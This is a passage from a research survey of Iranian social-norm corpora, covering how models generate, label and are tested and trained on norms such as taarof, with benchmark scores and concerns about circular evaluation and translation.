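None of these studies asked a model to list a country's norms from scratch and compared the result with a list written by people, so any conclusion about model-generated corpora is an inference. The most plausible inference is that models are reliable on norms that many societies share but weak on those that set a culture apart.

An invented example shows how this would affect the labels. Suppose that people around the world rate some behaviour at 0.3 on average, and Iranians rate it at −1.2. A model that recovers 40% of the difference would estimate the Iranian rating at

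0.3 + 0.4 × (−1.2 − 0.3) = −0.3

If ratings below −1 count as taboo, the model would label the behaviour normal. It would label most behaviours correctly, because most lie close to the world average, but it would mislabel those that justify a separate Iranian corpus. It would also not be especially likely to propose this behaviour when asked for something distinctively Iranian.

There is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Claude supplied distinctive norms when the ISN team asked for them, and the reviewers marked many of the final records as specific to Iran. Named, well-documented customs, such as those of Nowruz, are in the training text, so a model can list them even if it is bad at estimating averages. Models are probably weaker on differences of degree that few people write about, such as how acceptable it is to eat on a bus or laugh loudly in a restaurant. GPT-5's estimates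 correlated with the real differences between societies at only 0.07 for talking, an ordinary behaviour, compared with 0.62 for kissing.

Generation could be easier or harder than estimation. A model that lists norms can include only those it has high confidence in, which would help explain GPT-3's good marks in the NormBank comparison. In the Indian stories, however, models failed to use information they had learned. A generated corpus could therefore be mostly correct but omit much of what the model had learned.

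### Testing models on norms that a model proposed

A test built from a model's output is partly circular if what the model has learned limits the norms it can generate. Suppose a society has 1,000 norms and the model has learned 600 of them. Nearly all the true norms it generates will come from those 600. Native speakers can delete the false norms and correct the labels, but they will see few, if any, of the other 400. The model could then score close to 100% on the finished test despite having learned only 60% of the society's norms.

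ISN has a milder form of the problem. Because people supplied the labels, the test can show when Claude misjudges an action it proposed itself. But Claude still chose the actions, except in the 199 records that reviewers added. If a model labelled 90% of Claude's 1,500 records correctly and 60% of the reviewers' 199, its overall score would be about 86%. The drop on the reviewers' records would be visible only if the two groups were scored separately.

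The Indonesian study suggests that testing a model other than the generator is a weak remedy. The models that Putri and colleagues tested, including one trained mainly on English, generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the human-written ones. The gap was narrower for the GPT models, perhaps because they were already close to full marks. Models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes, so a norm that one model leaves out of a list is likely to be one that other models haven't learned either.

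Using a model to grade the answers adds another source of circularity. In CultureSynth, GPT-4 suggested the topics, and a version of GPT-4o judged the answers and also ranked first among the 14 models tested. Zhang and colleagues repeated the grading with a Qwen model, which agreed with the original judgments 85% of the time and produced nearly the same ranking. GPT-4o's first place is therefore unlikely to be due simply to the judge's bias towards its own answers. However, both rounds used the same topics, so changing the judge did not address any bias in how the topics were chosen.

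Circularity affects training too. If a team trains a model on generated norms and tests it on others from the same generator, a good score may show only that the model has learned the generator's patterns. *RENOVI* avoided this by testing only on human dialogues, and the poor result for norm categories would not have been found otherwise.

The most direct safeguard is to have people write part of the test without seeing any generated norms. Putri and colleagues advise anyone who uses their generated questions to also report results on the human-written ones. The difference between the two scores then estimates how much the generated part inflates the model's score, provided that the two parts cover similar topics.

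### Dividing the work between people and models

The usual reason for generating norms is cost. Putri and colleagues spent over 3,000 dollars on about 3,000 human questions, or roughly a dollar each, a price that also covered having five other people answer every question. Generated drafts cost almost nothing to produce, but someone has to read those that fail as well as those that pass. If *c* is the cost of reviewing one item and *y* is the share of drafts that survive, each usable norm costs *c*/*y*. A person who writes a norm for *w*, with one review afterwards, costs *w* + *c*. Generation is therefore cheaper when

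w > c × (1/y − 1)

ISN kept 1,500 of 2,100 candidates, so *y* was 0.71, and generation saved money if writing a norm cost more than 0.4 times as much as reviewing one, which it almost certainly did. For the *Global PIQA* group that kept only 14.6% of its drafts, writing would have to cost nearly six times as much as reviewing for generation to save money. Whether a model saves money depends on the share of its drafts that are good, which a team can estimate by reviewing the first hundred.

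People and models differ little in correctness. Either may be more accurate, and review narrows the gap further. The stronger reasons to use human writers are coverage, variety and depth. A reviewer can fix a wrong label in a few seconds, but turning a question about the ingredients of crackers into one about *kerupuk rambak* amounts to writing a new question. Generating more drafts with the same model doesn't help much either if they cluster around the same themes.

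This suggests that people should decide what the corpus covers. They can list the topics, as the Indonesian team did, and have a model draft the wording. They can also write the norms that distinguish the culture, including those that differ only slightly in degree, while a model drafts the widely shared norms that a corpus needs for comparison. NORMCRAFT's comparison of generators could help in choosing the model.

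For a corpus meant for both training and testing, the Chinese dialogue studies support using a human-written test set and a training set that combines a few hundred human examples with a larger number of synthetic ones. The human examples are important despite being few, because training on synthetic data alone gave poor results on norm categories.

Models could also help with labelling, because their errors differ from those of people. With only three reviewers per record, a model's prediction might be a useful addition, particularly on widely shared norms. In the training set, a team could average it with the human votes. Doing this in the test set would bring back the circularity, because the correct answer would depend partly on a model's output. Test-set predictions should only be used to flag records for a second review, and people who have not seen the prediction should decide the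 label.

Whatever the mix of human and machine-generated norms, each record should state who proposed, worded and labelled the norm. ISN's published columns do not separate the reviewers' 199 norms from Claude's, so nobody outside the team can check whether the reviewers' norms are harder for models. Three short columns recording this information would have made that check possible.

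## Testing and training language models on a finished corpus

The work on the Iranian corpora included fine-tuning small models on PSN and testing larger ones on ISN.

### The ISN test

Saffari and colleagues tested six models in October 2024: GPT-4o and five open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen2 7B and Aya 23 8B). Each prompt contained a record without its label, short definitions of the three labels, and an instruction to answer with only a label. The team gave the records in English or Farsi, and either named Iran or left the country out. They also tried presenting the environment, the person and the norm as separate fields or in a single sentence.

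The separate fields generally produced higher scores. One reason may be that the published sentence has slots for the environment and the norm but none for the person. If the team used it exactly as printed, the records for a teacher and a student using a phone in class would have produced the same question with two different correct answers. Fewer than a third of the records specify a person, though, so this can't explain the whole difference.

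The main score is weighted F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, weighted by each label's share of the records. With separate fields, naming Iran raised GPT-4o's score from 0.577 to 0.609 in English and from 0.570 to 0.581 in Farsi. The paper concludes that naming the country did not help in Farsi. That is plausible for GPT-4o, since a gain of 0.011 on 1,699 records could easily be chance and the use of Farsi already suggests the country. But the conclusion doesn't fit Aya, whose score in Farsi rose from 0.385 to 0.532.

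The results for the sentence layout are also mixed:

| Model | English, no country | English, Iran named | Farsi, no country | Farsi, Iran named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.345 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.434 | 0.487 | 0.378 | 0.405 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.398 | 0.470 | 0.383 | 0.345 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.435 | 0.440 | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.402 | 0.464 |
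| GPT-4o | 0.462 | 0.540 | 0.489 | 0.550 |

(The paper prints 0.581 for GPT-4o in the last column, but its scores on the three labels average to 0.550. The printed figure matches the one for the other layout, so it may be a copying error.)

Naming Iran raised all six scores in English, two of them barely, but only four of the six in Farsi. GPT-4o's gain in English came mostly from taboos, where its F1 rose from 0.500 to 0.715. When no country was named, it presumably applied looser standards to acts such as drinking alcohol.

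### What the scores mean

A model that always answered "expected" would be right on 44.9% of the records. Its precision on that label would be 0.449 and its recall 1, so its weighted F1 would be

0.449 × (2 × 0.449 × 1 / 1.449) ≈ 0.28

All six models beat this, some only narrowly. Two other reference points are harder to beat. The first is the score of a hypothetical model that recognizes every expected and taboo norm but labels every normal one "expected". The second is the score one reviewer would get against another reviewer's labels, estimated from the agreement figures given earlier. GPT-4o's scores here are for the sentence layout in English with Iran named.

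| | Expected | Normal | Taboo | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "expected" | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Perfect except on "normal" | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| One reviewer against another | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o came close to the reviewers on "expected" and fairly close on "taboo". Its average was low mostly because it almost never identified "normal" correctly. Qwen2 scored zero on that label in all four conditions of the sentence layout. The reviewers often disagreed about "normal" but still did far better than the models, so vague definitions only partly explain the models' low scores.

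The paper reports scores of 0.61 for general norms and 0.55 for norms specific to Iran. The first figure matches GPT-4o's score for the whole corpus, which suggests that the team may have compared the specific norms with all norms. If so, the score for general norms alone would be about 0.66, and the gap would be about 0.11 instead of 0.06. Differences in the mix of labels could also explain some of the gap, since a group with more "normal" records would be harder regardless of scope.

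Saffari and colleagues also analysed a model's mistakes on taboos. It labelled 118 other norms as taboo and missed 115 of about 408 real taboos, so it was not consistently too strict or too lenient. Its mistakes included predicting that Iranians expect non-Muslims to read the Quran and recite Ramadan prayers. The norms it wrongly labelled as taboo often involved women, teachers and Muslims, and the taboos it missed often involved women, students and non-Muslims. Women may appear in both lists only because gender is the most common attribute in ISN's records, so error rates for each group would be more informative than counts.

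### Newer models on ISN's norms

*TARAZ* provides the closest thing to a newer ISN score. It turned 535 of the ISN norms into short-answer questions in Farsi. GPT-5, acting as judge, accepted 44.3% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3, 42.1% from Claude Opus 4.1 and 41.7% of its own. It accepted 81.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's answers on BLEnD's everyday facts. *TARAZ* concludes that Iranian norms remain an open challenge even for leading models.

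The format probably accounts for much of that gap. BLEnD's questions have 3.7 accepted answers on average, while the ISN questions have one each. If a question asks what customers do in a bazaar and the accepted answer is "bargain", a model that mentions drinking tea with the shopkeeper gets no credit, even if many customers do that. A third set of questions also has one accepted answer each, but its questions follow stories of about a hundred words that narrow the possibilities, whereas the ISN questions average nine words. GPT-5 got 74.5% of the third set right.

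These percentages are not comparable with F1 scores, and the models tested already have successors. (*TARAZ* also reports an automatic similarity score, but on the ISN questions it is almost always exactly five points above the judge's, which looks like an error.)

### What translation can do to a norm

ISN's English version makes the corpus usable for people who don't read Farsi, but translation can change what a record describes. Farsi has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator who writes "he" may specify a gender that the original left open. Farsi also has a familiar and a formal "you", so "Addressing a professor as 'you'" sounds harmless in English but could describe something rude if the original used the familiar form. *TARAZ* gives taarof as an example of a word with no English counterpart. A translator who writes only "being polite" omits the repeated offers and refusals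 that the norm is about.

Test makers sometimes replace foreign details with local ones. Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MELAC* when they adapted English tests for Iran. A language model picked out terms that needed a local equivalent, and three Iranians with advanced English reviewed the translations, agreeing with a kappa of 0.92. Replacing details works in an arithmetic problem, where swapping one fruit for another doesn't change the answer. In a norm corpus, the local detail is often the norm itself, so a translator does better to keep the Persian term and explain it.

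Descriptions of how the ISN team translated the norms differ. One credits professional translators, but according to the 2025 paper, Claude translated them and native speakers checked the translations in two rounds. Native speakers are less likely to notice a missing meaning than a wrong one, because they already know the norm and can fill the gap without realizing it. The difference between GPT-4o's scores of 0.609 in English and 0.581 in Farsi may therefore reflect the wording of the translations as well as the model's command of Farsi.

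### From labels to conduct: the taarof benchmark

A model can label a norm correctly and still break it in conversation. Gohari Sadr and Heidariasl tested how models behave in conversation with TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-plays. Each gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to reply as the second person. In one, a taxi driver says "be my guest" at the end of a ride, and the model, as the passenger, should insist on paying.

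About 70% of the role-plays call for taarof. In the others it would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and the chief executive might offend by refusing it. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met an expectation drawn from academic and cultural sources, and it agreed with human judgements on 94% of 50 replies. The table shows the percentage of suitable replies:

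| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models from 2024 | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The right-hand column is weak evidence of knowledge about Iran, since anyone who habitually answers directly will do well there. Where taarof was expected, the models did no better than non-Iranians.

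General politeness did not help much with taarof. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the model's replies met expectations in situations that called for taarof. The typical mistake was to accept an offer immediately with warm thanks.

Persian prompts raised DeepSeek-V3's score where taarof was expected from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Local-language prompts brought much smaller improvements in the survey of 16 societies described earlier. The gain may be larger for taarof because it relies on set phrases that often appear together in Persian training text. A rating of how appropriate it is to laugh on a bus has no such verbal cue.

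Replies could also pass with bad reasoning, because the judge checked only whether they matched the expected behaviour. In one role-play, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner on the grounds that the man customarily pays, although taarof would require the same offer to a man. GPT-4o scored 43.6% with female users and 30.9% with male users, and such stereotypes may explain some of the difference.

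TaarofBench is too narrow to measure cultural alignment in general, as *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects, and a team would need something like ISN for breadth. But breadth alone would not have shown that a model can sound polite without following the custom. Newer models still have some trouble recognizing the intent behind polite wording. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of mock politeness (courteous words used as an attack), the best of 33 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 73.5 out of 100.

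### Norms for people and norms for the AI system

TaarofBench gives the model a human role to play, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot should practise taarof when it speaks as itself. An Iranian user might like a modest answer to a compliment but be annoyed by a chatbot that ritually declined a request before fulfilling it.

Cheng and colleagues build this distinction into Cultural Compass, their scheme for classifying norms. Some norms apply only between people, such as how to behave in a restaurant. Others also apply to the AI system, and Cheng and colleagues give the example of a Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth or politics uninvited. People may also hold AI systems to different standards than they hold each other. Earlier research found that users relax norms of reciprocity with AI systems, and they may expect more deference from a machine than from a person.

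The 40 test prompts for each norm come from combining four purposes (such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation), five ways of involving the norm, and two versions, with and without the country's name. A reply breaks a norm between people if it misleads the user about the norm or encourages the user to violate it. It breaks a norm for the AI system if the reply itself is inappropriate. The percentages of violations were:

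| Model | Between people, no country | Between people, country named | AI system, no country | AI system, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Naming the country led to a clear improvement only for Gemini, and only on norms between people. All three models broke fewer norms for Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than for China or South Korea. Cheng and colleagues have not yet compared the judging models' verdicts with human ones, so the large differences between models are more credible than changes of one or two points.

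ISN could supply norms for a test like this, but it has no field to mark which ones apply to an AI system. Most of the norms concern physical acts, so a chatbot can break them only by giving bad advice. A yes-or-no column would be enough to identify the few norms that also govern how the chatbot should talk.

### Fine-tuning on PSN

The PSN team fine-tuned four small models of an older type, which assign labels instead of writing text. RoBERTa's weighted F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.73 in English, and that of ParsBERT, a Persian model, rose from 0.12 to 0.70 in Farsi. These improvements look larger than they are because, before fine-tuning, such models usually haven't been trained to choose among the new labels, so their scores are close to random. Always answering "expected" would have scored about 0.35 on PSN. A fairer baseline is Llama 2 7B, which can follow written instructions and scored 0.63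 in English without any training on the corpus.

After training, RoBERTa scored 0.81 on "expected", 0.75 on "taboo" and 0.56 on "normal". These scores show that it learned something from the records, but not necessarily about Iran, because many labels follow from the wording. "Showing respect" is nearly always expected, for example, and "insulting" is nearly always taboo. The paper's description of the experiment also omits how the team split the records. If the same action appeared in training and testing with slightly different environments, the model could often reuse the label. It would help to train a second model on the actions alone and to test on actions that never occur in the training set.

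Training on more Persian text does not replace labelled examples. For *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) wrote pairs of scenarios for 81 customs, one following the custom and one breaking it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the scenarios that followed a custom and rejected 73% of those that broke one. Dorna2, a version with further training on Persian text, accepted 91% but rejected only 30%. It had mostly become more likely to accept scenarios of either kind, and its average accuracy across the two kinds fell from 68% to about 61%. A corpus that includes taboos can teach a model what to reject, which ordinary text about customs seldom states.

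### Training on pairs of replies

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. For each pair, training increases the quantity

log(new probability of preferred reply / old probability) − log(new probability of rejected reply / old probability)

The model therefore learns from the contrast between the replies. Norm corpora with contrasting records are a natural source of such pairs.

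Gohari Sadr and Heidariasl tried both methods on Llama 3 8B, using 532 training examples. On held-out role-plays that called for taarof, suitable replies rose from 37% to 59% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 79% with DPO. Putting 12 examples in the prompt produced 58%. Judging by the percentages, this part of the test had 78 role-plays, so fine-tuning beat the 12 examples by only one. DPO's lead is much more convincing. Its score is close to that of native speakers, but GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and judged the results, so the model may have learned GPT-4's version of taarof along with the Iranian one.

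*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* applies the same approach to 22 countries. Its dataset, ArabPref, has 31,060 training pairs in English and Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the pairs from behaviours described in travel blogs, embassy advice and CultureBank. Native speakers reviewed the test material but not the training pairs. They rejected about 15% of the English test candidates, so the training set may contain a similar share of bad pairs.

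The best results came from combining ArabPref with CARE, another preference dataset. The table shows accuracy on 992 multiple-choice questions in each language:

| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 7B, untrained | 49.6% | 39.4% |
| Jais 7B, DPO on ArabPref and CARE | 53.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO on ArabPref and CARE | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 79.2% | 75.9% |
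| Qwen3.6-Plus, untrained | 80.5% | 76.5% |

The gains are modest, and a larger model without this training does far better. Ratings of written replies improved much more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same two datasets raised GPT-4o's average rating of Jais's English replies from 3.74 to 4.62 out of 5. Training may have changed how Jais writes about customs more than its ability to tell one country's customs from another's.

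### Training a separate norm generator

Zhang and colleagues leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to supply it with the norms that apply. For this system, NORMCRAFT, they turned 610 seed norms from 124 countries and regions into 1,290 scenarios in which a person has followed the norm, broken it or not yet acted. The second model, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, learns to state the same norm in all three cases, so it can't treat whatever the person did as the custom. For a question about sunscreen, its output might prompt the answering model to mention suitable clothing.

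With a small Qwen model writing the answers, this raised the two scores used earlier to compare norm generators, coverage from 52.4% to 76.8% and faithfulness from 31.7% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning the answering model raised them less, to 58.8% and 39.1%. It also lowered that model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 94.0% to 83.5%, while the separate generator raised it to 97.7%.

Retrieval did worse. Adding the three closest training norms to the prompt slightly lowered coverage, to between 49% and 51%. A few hundred norms from around the world will rarely include the one needed to answer a question, and irrelevant norms can worsen the model's answers.

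In the earlier comparison of generators, Claude Opus 5.5 beat NORMCRAFT on coverage but trailed it on faithfulness. Their faithfulness scores were nearly equal on the most common type of question, and NORMCRAFT's advantage came from the other two types. The measure counts only norms that match the reference, so Opus may also have lost points for true norms that the reference omitted. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test was 94.9% with Opus's norms and 97.7% with NORMCRAFT's.

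The same Qwen generator did almost as well as NORMCRAFT without training, reaching 74.1% coverage and 49.3% faithfulness with three examples in its prompt. Two people scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them, and they rated this version slightly higher than NORMCRAFT, though the difference could be due to chance. The 12 taarof examples had also matched ordinary fine-tuning. A team with a finished corpus should therefore try putting a few well-chosen records in the prompt before paying for training, and leave those records out of the test.

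### When a description becomes an instruction

Training can turn a record of a norm into a rule for the model, even if nobody decided that the model should endorse that norm. In a preference pair, for example, behaviour that Iranians consider taboo would become the rejected reply, and the model would learn to avoid or discourage it.

Saffari and colleagues say they want to represent norms "as observed", not to give advice or set standards of behaviour. Yet the PSN paper had recommended the data for training models "aligned with local norms and values". Other projects explicitly aim for adherence. In *ELAB*, for example, Pourbahman, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) evaluate Persian models partly on whether they adhere to culturally accepted behaviour. Expecting adherence is reasonable for greetings but harder to defend for ISN's norms on dress or on a father's consent to marriage, which many Iranians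 dispute.

An Iranian woman who asks a chatbot about going out without a headscarf needs to know the law, the likely reactions and how these vary from place to place. A model that has learned to treat "taboo" as a moral judgment may instead tell her that it would be wrong. Even a model without such training can present an impression of a culture as a rule. In one taarof role-play, where the norm being tested had nothing to do with gender, a female colleague offered GPT-4o some of her lunch. It replied that sharing food was inappropriate in Iran, especially given their genders.

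Zhang and colleagues warn against "treating a prevalent practice as an obligation". They recommend presenting generated norms as expectations that hold only in some contexts, and letting users explain their circumstances, contest a norm or decline advice based on it. A separate norm generator makes this easier because it produces the norm as text that a user or developer can inspect. Gohari Sadr and Heidariasl add that a system should let people choose whether it adapts to a culture, instead of guessing their background.

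The wording of the training examples also matters, because "this is inappropriate" omits the country and the descriptive claim in "most people in Iran would disapprove of this". Before and after training, a team can ask the model about the same acts without naming a country, or about Iranians living in Canada. If its answers move towards ISN's labels, the model has started to apply Iranian norms outside Iran, an error that ScopeBench calls scope inflation. Asking whether an act is wrong, separately from whether Iranians disapprove of it, would show whether the model has also adopted the norm as its own standard.
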